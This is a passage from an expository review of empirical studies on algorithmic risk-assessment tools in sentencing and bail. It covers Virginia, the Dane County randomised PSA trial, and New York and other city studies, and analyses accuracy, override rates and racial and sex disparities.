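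Every version leaves young defendants worse off relative to older ones, but doesn't always send more of them to jail. In the first version, nobody gets a longer sentence than the judge actually imposed. Since about 27 percent of eligible defendants were under 23, we can infer from the figures that the incarceration rate would have fallen by roughly 10 percentage points for them and 22 points for everyone else. Judges' actual decisions raised it by about 4 points for the young and left it almost unchanged for older defendants.

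Judges therefore helped young defendants when they gave lenient sentences to those with high scores, but not when they rejected recommendations for diversion, because some of the people they jailed against the tool's advice were also young. A county that wanted to keep the leniency but limit the rejections could require judges to give a written reason for rejecting diversion and leave them free to be lenient with defendants who score above the cut-off.

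Stevenson and Doleac expect the same reluctance to jail young people to affect bail decisions, where the PSA also counts youth as a risk.

### Race

The tool doesn't use race, but white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be rated low risk than Black defendants with the same guideline sentence. Earlier incarceration, employment, sex and marital status contributed most to the gap in scores. Based on the scores alone, one would have expected the tool to widen racial disparity in sentencing.

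Stevenson and Doleac found no such change statewide. Their estimate for incarceration was close to zero, though they could not rule out a 12 percent rise in the length of Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. They suggest that judges were already sentencing Black defendants more harshly, so those defendants' higher risk scores changed little. The appendix shows that after judges had the scores, Black defendants still got sentences about 12 percent longer than white defendants with the same judge, score and guideline sentence. The difference did not shrink when Stevenson and Doleac adjusted for their own prediction of reoffending, which included race.

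The working paper then looked separately at the judges whose sentences jumped most at the cut-off, on the reasoning that they used the tool most. In their courts, the incarceration rate for Black defendants rose by about 4 percentage points relative to white defendants, and their relative sentence length by about 17 percent. Part of the increase came from the scores, and part came from overrides, since judges were more likely to be lenient to a white defendant with a high score than to a Black defendant with the same score.

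This is a warning sign, as Stevenson and Doleac call it, but the evidence is weak. The 4-point rise is not statistically significant by the usual standard, though the rise in sentence length is. Judges who respond strongly to a score may also differ from their colleagues in other ways. If disparity grew in these courts but not across the state, it must have shrunk elsewhere, by roughly 5 points on the working paper's figures. The tool is unlikely to have caused a change that large among the judges who responded to it least, so chance may account for part of both results.

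Full compliance would not clearly have made racial disparity worse either. The working paper estimated a relative rise of 3.7 points in the incarceration of Black defendants, but none of the four versions in the published appendix shows a significant change in incarceration. Sentence length rises significantly only in the first version, where everyone rated low risk avoids custody. White defendants get low scores more often, so they benefit more as a group when a low score brings more leniency.

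### Why reoffending did not fall

Stevenson and Doleac favor the explanation that judges had aims other than preventing crime. Judges were more lenient toward women and young people, and there was some evidence that they were also more lenient toward the unemployed. They did not seem to be correcting the tool's mistakes, because Stevenson and Doleac's own prediction of reoffending did not help explain whom judges diverted. A tool that relies heavily on age is less useful if judges are unwilling to incarcerate people for being young.

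That explains a smaller benefit, but it doesn't easily explain the lack of any benefit. Judges jailed more young people after the tool was introduced, and reoffending did not fall even in the courts that used the scores most. The data also can't show why people made their decisions. A prosecutor might offer a 20-year-old probation out of mercy, or because the evidence was weak.

Another possibility is that incarceration causes crime, for instance by making it harder to find work later, and that this cancelled the benefit of imprisoning high-risk people. Stevenson and Doleac tested this at the cut-off, where otherwise similar people got different sentences. Defendants just above it were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years and 6 percentage points less likely within seven. If incarceration had made people more dangerous, these defendants should have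 been more likely to face a new charge over the longer period.

The result counts against the theory, but it is too large to accept without question. Scoring just above the cut-off raised the incarceration rate by only about 6 or 7 percentage points. To produce this result, incarceration would have had to prevent more than one person from being charged for each extra person locked up, unless longer sentences for people who would have been incarcerated anyway accounted for much of the effect. There was no significant effect on new convictions. The test also covers only people near the cut-off, who may respond to prison differently from those with the highest scores.

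The simplest explanation is that the tool did not predict very well. In a comparison of one person who reoffended with one who did not, the person who reoffended had the higher score 58 percent of the time, according to the appendix. Chance would give 50 percent, and COMPAS reached about 70 percent in Broward County. Stevenson and Doleac's own model used more data and a more complex method but reached only 59 percent, so the simplicity of the points system does not explain the weak predictions. They point out that everyone the tool scored had committed a similar, fairly minor felony, which makes it harder to distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk ones.

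The scores did predict reoffending to some extent. Among people who avoided custody, the reoffending rate was about 14 percentage points higher in the highest-scoring tenth than in the lowest-scoring tenth. But a gap of that size can't reduce reoffending much when judges change only a few sentences. Suppose that, in every 100 cases, judges free 3 low-risk people and jail 3 high-risk people in their place. If the high-risk group is 14 points more likely to reoffend and jail prevents all of their reoffending, the gain is about 0.4 fewer reoffenders per 100 defendants. That would be hard to detect even in a study of this size. Weak prediction and limited use together could explain most of the disappointing result, even if prison does not cause crime.

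### The sex offender tool

The second tool could only authorise longer sentences, and at its first cut-off it worked as the state intended. People just above the cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than people just below, and their sentences were about 34 percent longer. Yet when Stevenson and Doleac compared rape cases before and after the tool's introduction with other felonies, they found that it had reduced the incarceration rate by 5 percentage points, from 96 percent, and shortened sentences by about 24 percent.

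For sexual assault, by contrast, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) found in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing* that incarceration and sentence length both rose. The state had raised both ends of the guideline range for sexual assault but only the top for rape, so lenient sentences for sexual assault were more likely to fall below the range.

This explains why the two offences differed, but not why sentences for rape fell. Stevenson and Doleac think it more likely that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency than that it persuaded them these defendants were less dangerous than they had thought. Albright suggests the release recommendation gave judges similar cover in Kentucky. It is hard to see how a judge could have learned from the score that a defendant was less dangerous, because it only ranks offenders against each other and gives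 no rate of reoffending. Judges do have reason to fear blame, since voters in California removed Judge Aaron Persky from office after he gave a Stanford student six months in jail for sexual assault.

Virginia's tool would have given judges this cover even though it didn't recommend leniency. Several judges gave the researchers this explanation, but it can't be tested directly with the sentencing data. There were also few cases to study, with only about 245 rape cases in Virginia in the year before the tool was introduced, compared with almost 7,500 cases that would have been eligible for the nonviolent tool.

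## Dane County, Wisconsin: a randomised trial

The Kentucky and Virginia studies mostly compare decisions before and after a law or tool was introduced, so other simultaneous changes can distort their results. Dane County largely avoided this problem by giving judges the PSA and its recommendation in about half of bail hearings, chosen in effect at random. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe this as the first real-world randomised trial of how an algorithmic risk score affects judges' decisions. Judges moved somewhat towards the tool's recommendations, but the trial found no significant change in new arrests, missed hearings, days in jail or racial fairness.

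### How the trial worked

Dane County includes Madison, the state capital, and had about 540,000 residents in 2018. About 5 percent were Black, while campaigners cited figures that put the Black share of the county's jail population at 48 percent (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*). Concern about racial disparities was one reason the county considered a risk assessment tool. The county agreed to test the PSA with the Access to Justice Lab, a research group at Harvard Law School.

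The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. It covered people still in custody at their first hearing, which the county aimed to hold within about 48 hours of arrest. People charged with misdemeanours could leave earlier by paying an amount set by a statewide schedule, so the trial mostly missed those who had the money. Court commissioners, who act as judges at this stage, chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

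Court staff calculated scores for every case. If the case number ended in an even digit, they gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. The lawyers on both sides could see it too. In odd-numbered cases, nobody at the hearing had the printout. A clerk issued the numbers in sequence, so prosecutors could not steer a case into one group. In both groups, judges read a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes told them about the defendant's job, family or record. The trial therefore measured what the printout added to an ordinary hearing.

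The printout was assigned by case number, so the two groups should have been alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. The county was also sending more text reminders about court dates and issuing more citations instead of making arrests during this period. Those reforms applied to both groups, so they can't explain a difference between them.

The trial randomised by case, so the same judges decided cases in both groups. A judge who sees from the printouts that a pending charge raises the score may start to give pending charges more weight in every case. The two groups would then become more alike, and the trial would understate the tool's influence.

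Imai and colleagues looked for such spillover by testing whether judges' decisions depended on how many people at the previous day's hearings had a printout. They found no sign of it (p = 0.71), but their simulations showed that the test could reliably detect only a large effect. It had an 80 percent chance of detecting spillover if going from no printouts to all printouts on the previous hearing date multiplied the odds of a harsher decision by about 2.7. The test is also poorly suited to detecting slow learning, because judges who absorbed the tool's logic over several months would decide cases in both groups differently, however many printouts they had seen the day before. A trial that gave the tool to some judges and not others would reduce this problem, but it would need many more judges than one county has.

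### How often judges agreed with the tool

The most detailed published results cover the first 12 months of cases and include only each person's first arrest in that period, for a total of 1,891 cases. The table, from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compares judges' decisions with the tool's recommendations. Researchers knew the tool's recommendation in every case, including those in which the judge never saw it.

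| | Tool recommended signature bond | Tool recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge without the printout (943 cases)** | | |
| Gave signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 195 (20.7%) |
| Set cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 149 (15.8%) |
| **Judge with the printout (948 cases)** | | |
| Gave signature bond | 543 (57.3%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Set cash bail | 70 (7.4%) | 173 (18.2%) |

Judges matched the recommendation in 69.9 percent of cases when they had not seen it and in 75.5 percent when they had the printout. The tool therefore changed perhaps one decision in eighteen, and a county that measured only the second figure might have overestimated its effect.

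When judges and the tool disagreed, the tool's recommendation was harsher about 70 percent of the time. The tool recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, and judges set it in about 25 percent. Where the tool recommended cash bail, judges decided against it 48 percent of the time when they had the printout and 57 percent when they did not. Where it recommended a signature bond, they set cash bail 11 percent of the time with the printout and 15 percent without it. The rates with the printout are the two override rates, a and b, that a developer would need to guarantee anything about outcomes.

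Judges became harsher towards people with a cash bail recommendation and more lenient towards the rest. These shifts cancelled out, and 705 people in each arm of the trial got a signature bond. Anyone who looked only at how often judges required money would have concluded that they had ignored the tool. Greiner and colleagues, who analysed a slightly larger set of 2,262 arrests from the same year, also found that the type and amount of bail varied much less in cases with the printout. This is some evidence that such a tool makes decisions more consistent, though consistent decisions can still be wrong.

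### Did the printout make judges more accurate?

Here a false negative is a signature bond followed by a new arrest, and a false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond. PBS Wisconsin described a hearing in May 2018 at which the commissioner called the choice a "close call" and followed the tool's recommendation of a signature bond. The defendant came to court two months later but missed a court date in October. That makes the decision a false negative if the outcome measured is missed court dates instead of new arrests. If the commissioner had set cash bail, nobody could have known whether it was a false positive, because of the selective labels problem.

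Randomisation gets round part of this problem. The researchers can't count the false positives in either group, but they can calculate how much the printout changed the number. The two groups should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Each of these people got either a signature bond, in which case the court saw the good outcome, or cash bail, which makes them a false positive. So if the printout raises the share of people who get a signature bond and have no new arrest by 1 percentage point, it must have lowered the share of false positives by 1 point. In symbols:

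FP(with) − FP(without) = TN(without) − TN(with)

FP and TN are the shares of all cases that are false positives and true negatives, respectively. A true negative is a case in which the person got a signature bond and had no new arrest. The false positive rate, by contrast, is a share only of people who would not have been arrested again.

Counts from Imai and colleagues, who used a slightly earlier version of the same data, show how this works.

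| Share of all cases | Without printout | With printout | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest (false negative) | 22.4% | 21.3% | −1.1 points |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 52.4% | 53.1% | +0.7 points |
| Cash bail, would have had no new arrest on a signature bond (false positive) | unknown | unknown | −0.7 points |
| Cash bail, would have had a new arrest on a signature bond | unknown | unknown | +1.1 points |

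On these figures, the share of wrong decisions was nearly 2 percentage points lower with the printout, well within the margin of error of about 7 points either way. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* used the updated data, adjusted for differences in age, charges and record, and found no significant change in either kind of wrong decision, overall or when split by race or sex. The researchers call these estimates relatively precise, but the sample is small enough that the printout could still have made decisions modestly better or worse.

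The researchers also looked for the kinds of cases where the printout would help most. Under the best rule they found, judges would see it only when the scores for missed hearings and new arrests were both relatively high and the tool had flagged a risk of violence. This would have reduced the share of wrong decisions by about 1 percentage point.

The method also assumes that the printout affects defendants only through the judge's choice between a signature bond and cash bail. This assumption could fail if judges with the printout also ordered more check-ins or drug tests, or if defence lawyers changed their advice after seeing the scores. Neither seems likely to matter much, but the researchers did not analyse release conditions.

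### What if the tool had decided alone?

No defendant in the trial had bail set by the tool alone, so the comparison between the tool and a judge is less exact. When the two agree, there is no difference to measure. When the judge gave a signature bond and the tool would have required cash bail, court records show whether the person was arrested again, and so which decision was right. The records can't show which was right when the judge set cash bail and the tool would have given a signature bond. There were 89 such cases among those decided without the printout.

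Suppose that 130 of the 195 people whom judges released against the tool's advice had no new arrest and 65 did (the 130 and 65 are invented). Nobody knows how many of the 89 people given cash bail would have been arrested again on a signature bond. The number could be anywhere from none, which would make cash bail needless in every case, to all 89, which would make the judges right every time. The true difference must lie between those extremes.

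| Tool's errors minus judge's errors, out of 943 cases | If none of the 89 would have been arrested again | If all 89 would have been |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | +41 | +130 |
| False negatives | −65 | +24 |
| All errors | −24 | +154 |

In this example, the tool certainly makes more false positives, but it could make more or fewer false negatives. The published bounds are tighter because they also use information from the cases with the printout, and the researchers then allow for chance. Their results are similar. The tool alone would have set unnecessary cash bail much more often than judges did, while the difference in false negatives was mostly not statistically significant.

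Whether the judge or the tool did better therefore depends on how bad each error is. In the example, the case most favourable to the tool is one where it avoids 65 false negatives but adds 41 false positives. Even then, the judge does better if a needless cash bail order is more than about 1.6 times (65/41) as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. The actual threshold for new arrests, allowing for chance, was 1.78. An earlier version of the paper gave 1.63 for missed hearings and 0.35 for violent arrests. No weighting from 0.01 to 100 clearly favoured the tool.

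The researchers conclude that the judge is preferable when the two errors are about equally bad or false positives are worse. For new arrests this slightly overstates the result, since the overall comparison is inconclusive when the errors are equally bad. It is also inconclusive for anyone who thinks a new arrest is worse than unnecessary cash bail. For violent arrests, the judge is preferable even if an arrest is nearly three times as bad as unnecessary cash bail, though many people would put the ratio higher.

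For non-white defendants, the tool alone would have made significantly more false positives and significantly more errors overall. For white defendants, the results for new arrests were inconclusive. These findings are a reason for caution about letting the tool decide, but they don't establish that it treats the two groups differently. A result can be significant in one group and not in another even when the true effects are similar, and the researchers did not report a test of the difference between the groups.

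Much of the tool's harshness probably comes from Dane County's table of recommendations rather than the PSA's predictions. The table recommended cash bail in 36 percent of cases because of where local officials had set its cut-offs. They could have moved the cut-offs to match the judges' 25 percent without changing any scores. The comparison shows that judges required cash bail unnecessarily less often than this table would have, but not that they were better at predicting who would be arrested.

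### A language model in the judge's place

The same method works for any rule that can produce a decision in every case, so the researchers also tried Llama 3, Meta's open-weight large language model. They told it to act as a judge in Dane County and gave it the 12 facts about each defendant that go into the PSA's recommendation. It had to answer 0 for release or 1 for cash bail and explain its choice. They configured it so that the same prompt always produced the same answer.

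Llama 3, a much more complex system than the PSA's points table, would also have set cash bail unnecessarily far more often than judges did, in the full sample and in every group by race and sex. As with the PSA, the difference in false negatives was generally not significant.

This was a narrow test. Under the prompt, Llama 3 was to choose release if the risk of unnecessary incarceration was "too high" and cash bail if the risks of missed hearings or crime were too high, but the prompt did not define "too high". A different prompt might have made the model more lenient. The judges also had more information, since they had read the police account and heard the lawyers. Llama 3 dates from 2024, and far more capable models exist now, so the result is poor evidence about what a current model would do. Researchers could test one on the trial's records without putting any new defendant at risk.

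### Men, women and race in the first year's data

Imai and colleagues had asked what each defendant in the first year's cases would have done under a signature bond, under bail of up to $1,000 and under higher bail. A "safe" defendant would come to court whatever the judge decided, a "risky" one would miss court regardless, and a "preventable" one would miss court only if the bail was too low. A helpful tool would make judges more lenient with safe defendants and stricter with preventable ones. The researchers estimated that 67 percent of defendants were safe with respect to missed hearings, 20 percent were risky and 13 percent were preventable at some level of bail.

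In the trial, the printout had little overall effect on decisions about any of these groups, but there were hints of a difference by sex. Judges with the printout seemed more lenient towards women at every level of risk, which suggests that the printout wasn't helping them tell high-risk women from low-risk ones. They seemed somewhat stricter towards men when there was a risk of violence. The share given cash bail, calculated from the published counts, shows the pattern.

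| Share given cash bail | Without printout | With printout |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 21% (41 of 196) | 16% (33 of 204) |
| Men | 26% (197 of 747) | 28% (210 of 744) |
| Non-white men | 29% (105 of 366) | 30% (110 of 368) |
| White men | 24% (92 of 381) | 27% (100 of 376) |

The gap between men and women grew from about 5 to 12 percentage points. The sample included only 400 women, so a change of that size in the raw figures could easily be chance. Imai and colleagues found in their statistical model that the printout significantly widened the gap between men and women with the same estimated risk of violence, except among those classed as safe. Since the PSA does not use sex, the difference may come from how judges responded to the scores or from other facts that differ between men and women.

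The researchers compared white and non-white men in the same risk category, leaving out women because there were too few to divide by race. The printout did not significantly change the gap in how judges treated the two groups. This is a stricter test than comparing detention rates, because it measures whether judges treat people who would behave alike in the same way. But nobody can observe which category a person belongs to, so the test depends on a statistical model.

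That model assumes that the data record everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour. But judges sometimes heard about a defendant's job or family, which the data leave out. Imai and colleagues tested how much such an unrecorded factor could matter and got broadly similar results, though the estimates for women became less certain. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* avoids this assumption by considering only how people would behave on a signature bond. As a result, it can't distinguish defendants whom bail would have deterred from those it would not.

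### The full trial

The final results came in January 2024, after two years of follow-up. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, confirmed that the printout had moved judges modestly towards its recommendations. The clearest example is people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new arrests. Judges gave them signature bonds in 58 percent of cases without the printout and 45 percent with it. Judges' use of bail set at $500 or less rose from 19 to 30 percent of cases, which offset most of that fall.

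About 28 percent of people in cases with the printout had a new arrest, compared with 27 percent in cases without it. That difference was not statistically significant, nor were the differences in violent arrests, missed hearings, days spent in jail or measures of racial fairness. Danser and colleagues conclude that the tool brought none of the improvements the county had hoped for and did no harm. Their summary gives no margins of error, so it is safer to say that the trial detected no effect than that the tool had none. Still, the full trial had far more data than the first year's analysis, and the result was the same.

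The researchers offer two explanations, which they describe as best guesses. One is that the PSA did not predict well in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail, those with high scores for missed hearings missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. This comparison may understate the tool's accuracy, because judges set higher bail for people with higher scores and the recommendations included closer supervision for some of them. Either could have reduced missed hearings. The comparison also excludes people whom judges kept in jail throughout.

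The other explanation is that bail itself made little difference to behaviour. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would miss court or be arrested again on one kind of bail but not on a stricter kind. If so, even a much better tool could have prevented few missed hearings or new arrests. For every 100 people with a score of 5, the printout moved about 13 from a signature bond to cash bail. If cash bail changed the behaviour of 5 percent of those 13, the tool would have prevented fewer than one missed hearing or new arrest. Using the earlier estimate of 13 percent for missed hearings, it would still have prevented fewer than two.

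In the first year's data, about 23 percent of people given cash bail were arrested again. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* would count most of those bail decisions as correct, on the reasonable assumption that these people would also have been arrested on a signature bond. But bail did not prevent their arrests. A tool that helped judges identify more such people could therefore make their decisions more accurate by this measure without making anyone safer.

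Cash bail is also a poor measure of detention. Wisconsin has no bail bond agents, so defendants must deposit the full amount. Someone who pays $300 and goes home that afternoon counts as a false positive in the same way as someone who spends months in jail. Some people given signature bonds stay in jail because immigration officials or another court have asked the jail to hold them. The trial also measured days in jail and found no significant change, which is better evidence about detention than the share of people given cash bail.

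### One county's evidence

Arnold Ventures funded the PSA's development and helped fund the research by Imai and colleagues, so a sponsor's bias against the tool is unlikely to explain the disappointing results. The results also fit the conclusion of *Man and Machine*, Dyevre's (2026) review of research on AI and judges, that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

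The results may not hold elsewhere. Dane County's judges already released three quarters of defendants on a signature bond, and the tool's recommendation was usually harsher when it differed from their decision. In Kentucky before 2011, judges released only about a third of defendants without money bail, and the state's default was far more lenient than they were. The same PSA scores could therefore lead to harsher decisions in a place like Dane County and more lenient ones in a place like Kentucky. All of the Dane County hearings also took place in one courtroom, and the published analyses treat the commissioners as a single judge, so they can't show whether some relied on the printout much more than others.

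The Access to Justice Lab planned a similar trial in Polk and Linn counties in Iowa, with two years of randomised cases and two more years of follow-up. In January 2024, Danser and colleagues were still investigating whether their two explanations held elsewhere, and promised to report the combined results to Dane County.

Dane County expanded its use of the PSA without waiting for the trial's results. Staff were to begin printing it for every eligible defendant in custody on 3 January 2020, when two years of follow-up remained (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* describes judges still using the PSA after the final report. Because the printout is now available in all of these cases, the county no longer has a comparison group.

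## New York City and an unnamed city: what if judges had followed the tool?

Supporters of risk assessment can reasonably argue that the disappointing results from Kentucky, Virginia and Dane County don't show what the tools could do, because judges rejected so many of the recommendations. Testing this argument requires estimating what would have happened if judges had followed the tool, which economists have done for New York City and for a large mid-Atlantic city they do not name. Their estimates suggest that following the tool would have brought large gains, at least where judges are poor at predicting who will miss court or be arrested.

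### A simulation without judges

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a machine-learning model on New York City bail cases and compared decisions based on its predictions with those of the city's judges. Because of the selective labels problem, they could not observe how the people in jail would have behaved if released. One of their workarounds relied on the fact that some judges release more people than others and that cases are assigned to judges more or less at random.

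Suppose two judges each get 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss court. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose court attendance is all on record, and have the model pick the 10 it rates riskiest. If 8 of those 10 missed court, jailing all 10 would have left 80 people free, of whom 10 missed court. The strict judge also released 80, but 14 of them missed court, so the model chose whom to jail better than she did.

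This comparison requires no guesses about anyone's behaviour, but it tests the model only on people whom a lenient judge had already agreed to release. If she had good reasons for jailing the other 10, the model's results partly reflect her judgment. The main results come from a broader simulation in which the model chose among all defendants. For that, the researchers had to estimate outcomes for jailed people from those of released people with similar records.

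In that simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7 percent with no change in the jailing rate, or the jailing rate fell by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. Violent crime fell too, and the model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. "Crime" here mainly means failure to appear in court, which is the risk New York law directs judges to base bail on.

In the simulation, the model made every decision, whereas a real court would give its score to a judge who could ignore it. If judges had accepted only a fifth of the model's changes, and those changes were typical of the rest, crime would have fallen by about 5 percent instead of 24.7 percent. The result shows how much room there was for better predictions in New York, but it isn't a forecast of what would happen if the city gave judges the model.

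In later work on New York, the economist Ashesh Rambachan was more cautious about replacing judges. He estimated that at least 20 percent of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. He also found that replacing judges entirely would have ambiguous effects, depending on what a policymaker wanted to achieve.

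### Sixty-two judges and their overrides

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who already had a tool and could override it. Their 2023 working paper, which has the same main findings and describes the data and methods in detail, covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in the unnamed city between October 2016 and March 2020.

The city's tool gave each defendant a score from 1 to 6 for failure to appear and another for new arrest. It recommended detention only for people with a 6 for new arrest, about 16 percent of cases. Judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing. Hearings were held by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. Prosecutors almost never attended, and public defenders added little.

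Judges released 54 percent of the people the tool recommended detaining and detained 12 percent of the people it recommended releasing. For every 100 defendants, the tool recommended detaining 16. Judges detained about 7 of those 16 and about 10 of the other 84. Their total of about 17 was close to the tool's 16, but the tool had recommended releasing more than half of the people they detained. These figures count anyone who couldn't pay bail as detained, so judges may not have intended every detention.

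A judge may override a tool because she wants to release more people than it does, or because she disagrees with it about who is risky. Angelova and colleagues wanted to measure only the quality of her predictions. They therefore compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate:

ΔM = (misconduct rate among the people the judge released) − (misconduct rate if the tool had released the same share)

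Misconduct here means missing court or being arrested again before the case ends. Suppose a judge releases 85 of 100 defendants and 15 of them commit misconduct, a rate of 17.6 percent. If only 12 of the 85 defendants with the lowest scores would have committed misconduct, the tool's rate would be 14.1 percent and ΔM, the difference between the two rates, would be 3.5 points. A judge who released more people than the tool recommended, but chose them in order from the lowest score up, would have a ΔM of zero.

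The 12 in this example is hard to measure, because the judge jailed some of those 85 low-scoring people. To estimate it, the researchers took everyone below a given score and compared the 62 judges' release rates for that group. Some judges had released 80 percent, some 90 percent, and some nearly all. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, drew a line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. Because judges got cases almost at random within each shift, the line at that point estimates the misconduct rate for the whole group. The line usually did not have to extend far, because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score.

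By this measure, 90 percent of judges did worse than the tool. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (15 percent) higher than if the tool had chosen the same share of people to release. About 69 percent of judges did worse than if they had picked the same number of people at random, though the margin of error on that figure is nearly 30 points either way. The researchers also built a machine-learning model like the one in the New York simulation, but it lowered misconduct by only another 0.4 points, so a simple points system could achieve most of the reduction.

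The working paper also reports that the city could have lowered its misconduct rate by releasing everyone. The rate was 15.9 percent among the people judges released and an estimated 14.7 percent among all defendants, which would mean that judges had jailed people who were less risky than those they released. But the number of people committing misconduct would still have risen. Judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and about 13 of those committed misconduct. If judges had released all 100, about 15 would have. The city would have kept 17 more people out of jail, and one or two more people would have missed court or been arrested. Many people would accept that tradeoff, but the lower rate does not mean less misconduct. The 14.7 percent could be wrong by about 2 points, so the people in jail may have been somewhat riskier than those released.

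### What set the better judges apart

The other 10 percent of judges did better than the tool. To find out why, Angelova and colleagues put judges who were at least 90 percent likely, based on the data, to have done worse than the tool in a weaker group, and everyone else in a stronger one. The stronger group therefore includes some judges who probably did worse than the tool, but as a group they did better than it, with misconduct about 1.5 points lower.

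The two groups of judges overrode the tool about equally often, and for people with similar scores. Judges' experience, political affiliation, race and gender did not predict their group, but judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely than others to be in the stronger group.

Both groups used the facts in the tool's formula in nearly the same way, so the difference between them probably lies in how they used other facts. Weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also 10 percentage points more likely to set cash bail, which requires a guess about what a defendant can afford. Stronger judges made more use of supervision and of drug and alcohol conditions. In the researchers' survey about setting cash bail, weaker judges gave more importance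 to demographic facts such as race, while stronger judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances.

Unrelated cases also influenced weaker judges' decisions. After hearing the case of a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they released other defendants 5.6 percentage points less often over their next four shifts. Stronger judges barely changed. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a short summary of the study, shows a drop of about 12 points for weaker judges by the second shift.

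A court that wanted to let only its stronger judges override the tool would have trouble identifying them, because estimates for individual judges are too noisy to rely on, even with more than three years of data. But past performance helps predict later performance. Judges who were predicted from the first half of their cases to be 1 point worse than the tool were, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

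All of this assumes that judges were trying to prevent misconduct. In Virginia, judges seem to have had other aims at sentencing, such as mercy towards the young, and a judge with such aims can look like a bad predictor. The assumption is safer in this city because the law there allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Judges might also care more about some kinds of misconduct than others, but when the researchers weighted each kind by its estimated cost to society, 91 percent of judges still did worse than the tool. The researchers also grouped defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of charge, and in each group at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the tool. Judges could still have had a forbidden aim that applied across all these groups, but such aims would have to be common among judges to explain results this consistent.

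Among defendants with the same likelihood of misconduct, about a third of judges had a smaller gap between white and non-white release rates than the tool did. More accurate judges also tended to be fairer, so the less accurate judges don't seem to have given up accuracy for racial fairness.

### Judges who follow the tool more often

In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a 2024 report from the research institute RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues compared judges who often followed a tool's release recommendations with judges who seldom did. Fifteen percent of judges followed fewer than 40 percent of these recommendations, and 22 percent followed more than 70 percent.

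Judges who often followed the tool released more than three times as many defendants as those who seldom did. Recidivism rates did not differ between defendants assigned to the two groups of judges, and racial disparities in detention were smaller where judges followed the tool more. Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the judges who seldom follow the tool did so more often, they could release more people and reduce racial disparities without affecting public safety.

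This evidence is encouraging for the tool's supporters because it comes from judges' actual decisions. But it supports the forecast only if both kinds of judge saw similar defendants, and the judges may have differed in more than how often they followed the tool. The area a judge represented and the judge's age and earlier occupation all helped predict how often the judge followed it. If the frequent followers also worked where more services were available to help people on release, some of their success would come from those services, and a judge elsewhere who began following the tool might not do as well.

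It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the tool's predictions. When a tool recommends releasing most people, a judge who follows it will release most people, but so will a lenient judge who ignores it. The finding may mainly show that many of the people whom stricter judges detain could safely be released, with or without a score.

### One tool under several rules

The New York simulation suggested that a model could reduce racial disparities. Whether a tool does so depends heavily on the rule that turns its scores into decisions. *Beyond the Algorithm*, a 2019 study from the Center for Court Innovation, a court-reform nonprofit, illustrates this. Picard, Watkins and colleagues built a tool purely for research and applied it to about 175,000 Black, Hispanic and white people arrested in New York City in 2015. The tool used criminal history, the current charge, age and sex to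 sort people into five categories by their risk of a new arrest within two years.

The tool ranked people about equally well in all three groups. When one person who was arrested again was compared with one who was not, the tool gave the higher score to the person who was arrested again 72 to 74 percent of the time. But the two-year rearrest rate was 43 percent for Black defendants, 34 percent for Hispanic defendants and 26 percent for white defendants, so Black defendants got higher scores on average. The researchers then calculated whom different rules would have detained if judges had always followed them. The overall figure for the second rule in the table is calculated from the group rates.

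| Rule | Black | Hispanic | White | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | 31% | 25% | 22% | 27% |
| Detain the top two risk categories | 37% | 29% | 18% | 31% |
| Detain only the top risk category | 22% | 16% | 10% | 18% |
| Detain everyone charged with a violent felony or domestic violence | 21% | 19% | 15% | 19% |
| Detain people with those charges only if they are in the top two risk categories | 13% | 14% | 13% | 13% |

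If judges had detained only defendants in the highest-risk category, they would have jailed fewer people in every group, including far fewer Black people. But the racial disparity, measured as a ratio, would have grown. Black defendants would have been more than twice as likely as white defendants to be in jail, rather than 1.4 times as likely.

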